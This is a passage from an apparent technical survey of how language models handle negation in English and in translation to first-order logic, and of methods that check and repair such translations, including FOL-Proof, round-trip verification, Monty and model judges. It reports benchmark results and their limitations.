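By this standard, the correct option is also a contrary. The original, L ∧ S ∧ D, is true in one of the eight combinations of truth values, so its logical negation is true in the other seven. ¬L ∧ S ∧ D is true in only one of those seven. Standard negation, as So and colleagues define it, negates the main clause and generally leaves subordinate clauses unchanged, which is how people usually deny such a sentence. But if a model put ¬ in front of the whole formula, none of the options would match.

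The definition does follow De Morgan's laws when "and" joins two main clauses. "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" becomes "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting", which is true in three of the four combinations of truth values for the two original clauses. The local negation, "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", is true in only one.

Conditionals follow the logical rule as well. The negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam" is "I study hard and I won't pass". In psychological research cited by So and colleagues, people often accepted "If I study hard, I won't pass" instead. In propositional logic, the two conditionals are not even contraries, since both are true if I don't study.

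Each model took the test with two prompts. The first only defines standard negation, while the second gives a step-by-step procedure that includes the rules for "and" and "if". Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Definition only | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 75.6% |
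| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8% | 51.4% |

Eleven people used the procedure on 50 of the items and averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. GPT-4.1 scored higher, but this doesn't show that it understands English negation better than they do, because the task rewards consistent use of a technical definition that the prompt states in full.

With the procedure, 71% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong choices were local negations. The model chose the local negation for 56% of the sentences with two main clauses, compared with 26% to 33% for the other sentence types. These two-clause sentences are the part of the test closest to translation, because a model that made the same mistake in a formula would write p ∧ ¬q for ¬(p ∧ q). Training on 3,772 sentences and their negations raised Llama's overall score from 51% to 73%.

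### Larger models and negation

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) ran existing negation tests on GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The models often behaved as if the "not" weren't there, and they reasoned badly from negated statements. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or even less so, according to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). Only training to follow instructions, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, reduced the problem.

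Instruction training has since become standard for chatbots, and larger models now usually do better. On Thunder-NUBench with the procedure, Qwen3 scores rose from 46% at 0.6 billion parameters to 62% at 8 billion and 76% at 32 billion. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, although negated questions still cause them trouble.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They took the original questions from six collections about facts, invented worlds and pictures, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". If a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.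 Repeating the answer is an error, since almost any city except Madrid correctly answers the negated question about Spain.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |

The repetition rates are high even for the two recent commercial models. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Repetition was more common when the model had been confident of its original answer. Models also tended to favour a particular replacement, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was the one they favoured.

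Some of this may be a sensible response to a strange question, since hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain and a reader could take the "not" for a typing error. Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with any of the four readings of "not" in NAF-Bench, so its 40% here can't reflect a general inability to process the word.

Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer on the two collections that ask about invented people described in an accompanying text, in 33% of cases on one and 65% on the other. Strongly memorized facts like "Madrid" therefore don't fully explain the repetition either.

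Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem considerably by training Gemma 3 12B to shift further away from its original answer the more confident it had been. They used questions from only one of the six collections. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on that collection and from 47% to 85% on the other five. The model's average on four general tests fell by less than half a percentage point.

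### What happens to "not" inside a model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied why models fail on such prompts. They gave six open-weight models unfinished sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", each with one right and one wrong continuation, here "mammal" and "frog". The models preferred the right word in 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the "not", they were right at least 92% of the time.

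But adding "not" made "mammal" more likely relative to "frog" in 95% to 98% of the 648 pairs, though often not by enough to make "mammal" the preferred word.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word's position to another. In the models' later layers, attention strengthens words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it. Blocking attention in these layers raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

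They then examined how the models reach correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the "not" first moves to the position of the phrase it negates. The middle layers then promote words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". They found signs of this in over 80% of the examples, and signs that the model suppresses "gas" and related words in over 30%.

Yoon and colleagues explain the failures differently. In the models they examined, negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, and the model repeats the original answer when this correction is too weak. Both explanations may be right, since the prompts and most of the models differed. In both, "not" changes a model's internal processing even when the final answer is wrong.

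This suggests that translation should be easier. To complete the sentence about amphibians, a model has to find another animal and rank it above "frog". To translate "Rex is not an amphibian", it only has to write ¬Amphibian(rex), which doesn't require an alternative. But Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit words such as "not", so their results don't cover "unhappy" or "nobody".

Going from "not gas" to "solid" would be an error in a formula. A liquid isn't a gas either, so Solid(x) is too strong a translation of "x is not a gas", just as Unhappy(x) is too strong for "x is not happy".

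### "Is it not correct that ...?"

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably", "might" and "must". In one of their 14,320 prompts, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes". Other prompts ask whether this conclusion is false, or whether it is "incorrect" or "not correct" to say it, which changes the correct answer to "no". Where possible, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the results mostly reflect immediate answers.

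Many models favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where the correct answer was "yes" and where it was "no", and took the lower figure as its score. Nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Gemma 4 31B did best with 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 57%.

These scores are weak evidence of how models handle negation. When Hasan and colleagues left out the negated questions, only ten models scored above 50%, so negation does not cause the models' preference for one answer.

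The wording of the negation made a large difference. The table compares questions that use "incorrect" or "invalid" with the same questions worded with "not correct" or "not valid".

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 78% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92% | 37% |
| Average of all 29 | 52% | 34% |

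Scores of 14% to 21% on yes-or-no questions are too low to come from guessing, so these models must have been using a different reading of the questions from the one used in the answer key. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that ...?" can be a way of inviting agreement, so a person could answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" to mean that he might. Scored by this reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets about 82% right and Claude Opus 4.7 about 79%, slightly more than they got with "incorrect" and "invalid". The models would also give these answers if they ignored the "not", but English speakers often ignore it in this kind of question too.

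The answer key is also doubtful for some inferences that don't hold. For example, one premise is that Savir might be at the party, and the key gives "yes" as the answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?". But "might" leaves open whether his presence is probable, so the answer should be "unknown". The key treats a statement that doesn't follow from the premise as false, much as the closed-world assumption does.

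Asking whether it is valid or invalid to conclude that Savir will probably be there avoids this problem. On questions with this wording, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rounded to 100%. Its overall score is much lower because, across all wordings, it got only 37% of the negated questions about faulty inferences right. Much of that shortfall probably comes from the ambiguous questions and the doubtful answer key.

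### From answering questions to writing formulas

A model can answer a negated question badly and still translate it correctly. Translating "What is not the capital of Spain?" means writing the condition ¬Capital(x, spain), which doesn't require knowing that the capital is Madrid. Translation tasks also usually use statements, which don't invite agreement the way "Is it not correct that ...?" does.

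A model can translate many short sentences correctly by copying the "not" into the formula, which doesn't require much understanding. Brunello and colleagues warn that a model could turn sentences into formulas using only their grammatical form. This approach would fail when the word order is misleading, as in "All that glitters is not gold", which would be translated as "Nothing that glitters is gold".

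Conversely, a model can write the right formula and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. This matters little if a solver does the reasoning, but more if the model answers from its own formulas without a solver or has to check whether a solver's conclusion makes sense.

Some errors in English probably carry over to formulas. A model that chooses a local negation over a standard one has mistaken the scope of the negation, and it may well misplace the ¬ in a formula too. The link is closest in systems that translate through English, such as Putra and colleagues' NL2Logic. When NL2Logic removes the outermost "not" from a sentence, the model has to write the rest as a complete sentence, which is roughly the Thunder-NUBench task in reverse.

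Separate studies have tested a few of the same models on both skills. The table shows their Thunder-NUBench scores next to their translation scores from Rabern and colleagues' LogicSkills and Brunello and colleagues' Grade Grinder test.

| Model | Chose the right negation | Correct translations | Translation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | LogicSkills |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 85% | LogicSkills |
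| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 84% | Grade Grinder |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 84% | Grade Grinder |

GPT-4o was 10 percentage points better than Qwen3-32B at choosing negations but 13 points worse at translating. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B were equally good at translating, though GPT-4o-mini was far better at choosing negations. The table is only weak evidence that the two skills are separate, because the translation scores include many sentences without a negation and the test conditions differed. The Thunder-NUBench prompt allowed only a letter as the answer, while Qwen3-32B reasoned at length in LogicSkills.

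A firmer answer requires one study that tests both skills in the same models under similar conditions. LogicSkills does this for translation and for judging arguments, but it does not report separate results for negation.

Bao and colleagues' NAF-Bench comes closest for negation. All three of its open-weight models did much better when they translated the text for a solver than when they answered directly, which is good evidence that a model can translate "not" more reliably than it reasons about it. But the prompt specified how to write each "not", so the result may not hold when a model has to work out the scope of a negation for itself.

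## Checking and repairing translations

Most of the studies so far score a model against a reference formula or a known answer. Someone translating a new contract or regulation has neither, so they need a check that uses only the sentence and the model's formula.

### Syntax checks and contradictions

A syntax check confirms that brackets match, every variable has a quantifier, and each predicate always has the same number of arguments. It cannot catch a missing "not", because removing a ¬ from a well-formed formula leaves another well-formed formula. For example, ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) and ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) both pass. Clark and Katz produced about 50,000 wrong formulas by making single changes to correct ones, and a syntax check accepted all of them.

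Syntax checks are still worth running. In another test, three small models produced 3,000 translations of long sentences, of which 1,288 were malformed. Rejecting these removed 56% of the wrong translations and none of the right ones, but the other 1,020 wrong translations passed.

A solver can also catch some wrong negations by looking for contradictions. Suppose a text says "No bird is a mammal", "Polly is a bird" and "Polly is not a mammal". If the model drops the negation from the first sentence, the three formulas contradict one another. The solver can identify the formulas that clash, as Brunello and colleagues explain in their survey, but not which one is wrong. Without the third sentence, there would be no contradiction, and the solver would miss the error.

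### How FOL-Proof reaches a verdict

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, works out the possible meanings of a sentence without a language model and compares them with the model's formula:

1. A parser applies the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, and returns up to 20 analyses of the sentence.
2. Another program lists the possible scopes of the quantifiers and negations, for up to 120 readings in total.
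3. An adapter turns each reading into a formula by fixed rules. For example, it always translates "No A is B" with a ¬ after the arrow.
4. Z3 checks whether any of these formulas is equivalent to the model's.

The system then gives one of four verdicts, shown here with invented examples.

| Verdict | Reason | Sentence | Model's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | The formula matches a reading | No bird is a mammal | ∀x ¬(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)) |
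| NotDerivable | The search is complete and no supported reading matches | No bird is a mammal | ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) |
| InvalidCandidate | The formula is malformed (here, y has no quantifier) | No bird is a mammal | ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(y)) |
| Abstain | The system can't reach a conclusion (here, the adapter doesn't cover "could") | No bird could be a mammal | ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) |

If FOL-Proof runs out of time, it abstains instead of rejecting the formula. However, it skips any analysis that the adapter can't convert, so it can reject a correct formula if the intended meaning is among the skipped analyses.

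The adapter covers simple statements with quantifiers, negation, "and", "or" and some conditionals. It excludes most relative clauses, words like "might", quantifiers like "most", and pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence. FOL-Proof also matches predicates only if they are the same apart from spelling or grammatical form, so it would not certify Took(ann, exam) ∧ ¬Passed(ann, exam) as a translation of "Ann failed the exam", because the sentence contains neither "took" nor "passed".

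Clark and Katz had to adjust the adapter for each dataset, with a language model's help. In RuleTaker, a set of rule puzzles similar to ProofWriter, "the cat" names an individual, while PrOntoQA treats "cat" as a class.

### Results on altered formulas

The changes that Clark and Katz made to correct formulas included adding or removing a negation, swapping a quantifier, reversing a conditional and deleting a condition. Z3 confirmed that each change affected the meaning. They then compared FOL-Proof with three checks that rely on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model:

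- As a judge, Qwen reads the sentence and the formula and accepts or rejects the formula.
- In the clause comparison, it describes the formula in English and compares the description with the original sentence, clause by clause.
- In the round trip, it translates the formula into English and back, as in ∀uto∃val.

Each cell in the table gives the share of correct formulas accepted, followed by the share of altered formulas rejected. LongFaithCheck is Clark and Katz's own set of long sentences, with seven to ten predicates each.

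| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen as judge | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |
| Clause comparison | 53% / 86% | 98% / 98% | 59% / 68% |
| Round trip | 90% / 22% | 93% / 17% | 5% / 96% |
| Syntax check | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

FOL-Proof rejected every altered formula, including every one with an added or missing negation. Clark and Katz don't break down the other checks' results by type of change.

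The round trip did badly because it doesn't use the original sentence. If a formula wrongly means "Every bird is a mammal", Qwen can describe it accurately, translate the description accurately and end up with the same wrong formula. The clause comparison uses the same model but includes the original sentence, and on PrOntoQA it rejected 98% of the altered formulas, while the round trip rejected 17%. On long sentences the round trip rejected nearly everything, probably because Qwen could rarely describe a long formula and translate it back without an error.

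FOL-Proof's perfect scores apply only to sentences it supports. The ProofWriter test started from 4,297 certified formulas. When Clark and Katz ran the system on all 8,049 correct ProofWriter formulas, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

### Results on model translations

Clark and Katz also tested FOL-Proof on translations by three small models, and it agreed with the reference formulas 99.7% to 100% of the time. The ProofWriter part of this test covers only 4,602 sentences within the supported English.

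The system wrongly accepted 52 formulas, 47 of which had a problem with the scope of a negation. These 47 are the 42 PrOntoQA formulas for "As are not B" and five formulas for sentences like "Some bird is not a mammal", which the models had translated as "No bird is a mammal". The grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence, including "some", but English speakers hardly ever mean this.

### Accuracy and abstention

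Clark and Katz then gave a solver only the reasoning problems for which FOL-Proof had certified the translations of the question and every premise. The table compares this with using the first translation that runs, without checking its meaning.

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20,058 | 19,021 | 9,000 |
| Unchecked: no answer | 10% | 4% | 48% |
| Unchecked: right, of those answered | 85% | 88% | 99% |
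| FOL-Proof: no answer | 74% | 30% | 43% |
| FOL-Proof: right, of those answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Selective accuracy, the accuracy on answered questions, can be misleading by itself, since a system that answered one easy question and refused the other 20,057 would also score 100%. The abstention rate alone can be misleading too, because a system can reduce it to zero by guessing. Multiplying selective accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all questions that the system gets right. For FOL-Proof on ProofWriter, this share is 25.5%, compared with 76.5% for unchecked translations.

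In the published results on ProofWriter, the check replaced 372 wrong answers with right ones and withheld about 2,300 other wrong answers. But it also withheld about 10,600 right answers, because it withholds the answer to any problem with even one uncertified premise.

A less strict policy is to use a certified translation if one exists and an unchecked translation otherwise. On PrOntoQA, this policy answered 87% of the questions with an accuracy that rounds to 100%, so the strict policy was stricter than necessary there. PrOntoQA's solver has to prove either the statement or its negation, so a faulty translation usually leads to no answer. On ProofWriter, where a failed proof can count as "false", the less strict policy was right only 88% of the time.

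### Repair with feedback from FOL-Proof

A rejected formula can go back to the language model for another try. Clark and Katz did this with 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck and allowed up to three attempts for each.

| Feedback to the model | Certified after repair |
|---|---|
| Only that the formula was rejected | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis | 22.8% |
| The diagnosis and the formulas of the closest readings | 62.6% |
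| All of this and a situation where the formulas disagree | 61.6% |

The large jump to 62.6% is weak evidence that the model can find its own mistakes, because at that point it could copy one of the formulas. It still failed in more than a third of cases.

The reading closest to the model's formula may also be the wrong one. Suppose a model translates "Some bird is not a mammal" as ∃x(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)). Adding ¬ before Mammal(x) gives the intended meaning, but adding it at the front of the formula gives "No bird is a mammal". The grammar allows both repairs, each changes the formula by one symbol, and FOL-Proof would certify either.

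### Round-trip repair of legal rules

FOL-Proof's grammar would handle most legal text poorly. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a grammar-free method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model translates a rule into a formula, describes the formula in English and translates the description into a second formula, using a fixed vocabulary throughout. Z3 then compares the two formulas.

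If the two formulas differ, a model reads the rule, the description and both formulas and decides which of the three steps went wrong first. The system repairs that step, reruns any later steps and compares the formulas again, for up to three rounds. The table shows how often the two formulas were equivalent at the end.

| Rules | Translator | No repair | Start again from the rule | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, with Claude diagnosing |
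|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 65% | 85% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 82% | 86% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 86% | 79% | 95% |

Targeted repair worked less well with GPT-5.2 because the model located the error in the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. The prompt had told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. Without that instruction, the rates fell to 9% and 16%, respectively, on the rules that had failed the first comparison. Using Claude for the diagnosis with the original prompt also solved the problem.

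These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, not accuracy. Z3 compares the formulas without using the original rule, as in Clark and Katz's round trip, so the check can miss a "not" that the first step dropped.

Many of the repairs also left the first formula, the one a user wants, unchanged. Claude traced the error to the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules. The other repairs changed the description or the second formula, so much of the rise from 45% to 85% probably comes from removing false alarms.

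Agreement between formulas is still some evidence that a translation is correct. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate model to check whether each rule's English description contradicted the rule or was unrelated to it. After targeted repair, the model flagged such mismatches 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they agreed. But it still flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed.

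One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing Z3's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the rule, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults. With so few formulas, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, the result suggests that a failed round trip is often a false alarm.

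Exceptions were one of four common causes of failures that no repair method fixed. For example, a rule might require drivers to signal unless they are in an emergency vehicle. The description tended to restate such an exception as a positive requirement, so the second formula had the opposite meaning.

### Comparing the description with the original sentence

Other systems translate a formula back into English and compare the result with the original text, which can reveal a "not" that the first translation dropped. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) do this in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* for statements about Java programs, such as what a list should contain after an insertion.

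The Monty system has a model write five candidate formulas and describe each one in English. The model then scores whether each description covers every clause of the original sentence and adds nothing. Monty also tests the candidates on the program. If the best candidate that holds in the tests and the best one that fails both score high enough, Monty prompts the programmer about a case where they differ. In the experiments, a separate program that had the correct formula answered in the programmer's place.

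| Sentences | Model | First attempt correct | Correct, of those Monty returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 written by a model | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| 39 written by a person | Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| 96 of the 416 | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| 96 of the 416 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 92.6% |

As with FOL-Proof, part of the gain comes from abstaining. On the 39 sentences written by a person, Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempts were correct for 25 and wrong for 14. Monty returned 23 correct formulas and four wrong ones, and gave no answer for the other 12 sentences.

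The clause score is a weak signal by itself. If we pick one correct and one wrong candidate at random, the correct one has the higher score only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Monty did worst on 66 sentences that were deliberately false of the program. Qwen2.5-Coder's first attempt was correct for 11 of them, but Monty returned only five correct formulas. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards statements that look true. A translator with this bias might remove a "not" that makes a sentence implausible, even if the user wants to test the false statement.

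### A model judges and people review

A model can also judge a formula by comparing it directly with the original text, without a back-translation. *claimcheck (2026)* cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which the direct method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for back-translation.

In their audit of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues used a judge to decide which formulas people should review first. The judge receives a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the symbols, and answers "yes", "no" or "?". A "?" means that the judge is uncertain or the sentence is ambiguous. If the answer is not "yes", the judge also proposes a new formula. Reviewers start with the formulas that received unreadable answers, then move to those marked "?", "no" and "yes", in that order.

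With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, 90% of the formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. If people reviewed the original formulas in random order, they would have to review about 76% of either dataset to reach 90%, because if 57.5% of the formulas are correct at the start, the share they have to review is 32.5/42.5.

Much of the saving in human review comes from corrections made by the judge, Gemma. MALLS had 42 wrong formulas out of 100, and people reviewed only five entries. To leave no more than ten errors, Gemma must have corrected at least 27 more formulas than it made wrong. For FOLIO, which had 117 wrong entries, the same calculation gives a difference of at least 35.

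Gemma answered "yes" for about half of the entries, and over 97% of these were correct. Weaker judges saved less work. With the best prompt for each, GPT-4o-mini required a review of 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS, and Qwen3-30B-A3B required 40% and 30%. Telling the judge to be especially sceptical made the results worse. On the Grade Grinder sentences, whose formulas were all correct already, the judges' changes lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points.

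The reviewers in these calculations are simulated and never make mistakes. The audit's real reviewers sometimes disagreed at first, so real reviews would probably take longer to reach 90%. Brunello and colleagues also recommend testing a judge on a small sample before using it on new data.

### Errors that each check misses

The table shows how each check would be expected to handle four invented translations. The first three are wrong and the last is correct.

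| Sentence | Model's translation means | FOL-Proof | Round trip between formulas | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bird is a mammal | Every bird is a mammal | rejects | passes if the later steps are accurate | probably objects |
| Some bird is not a mammal | No bird is a mammal | may certify | passes if the later steps are accurate | objects unless it misreads the sentence too |
| No bird could be a mammal | Every bird is a mammal | abstains | passes if the later steps are accurate | probably objects |
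| Ann failed the exam | Ann took the exam and didn't pass | does not certify | passes if the later steps are accurate | probably accepts |

A judge is most likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. The audit offers some evidence of this. On average, 93% of the existing dataset formulas that the three judges accepted were correct, compared with 84% of those they accepted among their own new translations. The 93% figure is somewhat inflated because all the existing Grade Grinder formulas were correct.

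Using several judges does not necessarily help. On the altered LongFaithCheck formulas, a majority vote among Clark and Katz's three small models rejected only 27%, compared with 50% for Qwen alone, because the other two rejected 29% and 5%. For one task, Kim and colleagues used a rule-based program instead of a judge to detect whether a model had proved a conclusion or its negation.

A solver can also make the judge's task easier. Brunello and colleagues' survey describes a system in which a solver compares two candidate formulas and, if they differ, finds a situation where only one is true. The language model then decides which formula fits the sentence. For "All that glitters is not gold", the situation might contain one glittering thing that is gold and another that isn't. As people normally understand the sentence, it is true there, while "Nothing that glitters is gold" is false, so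 the model can reject that reading. The method can't help if both candidates contain the same mistake, since the solver will find no difference between them.
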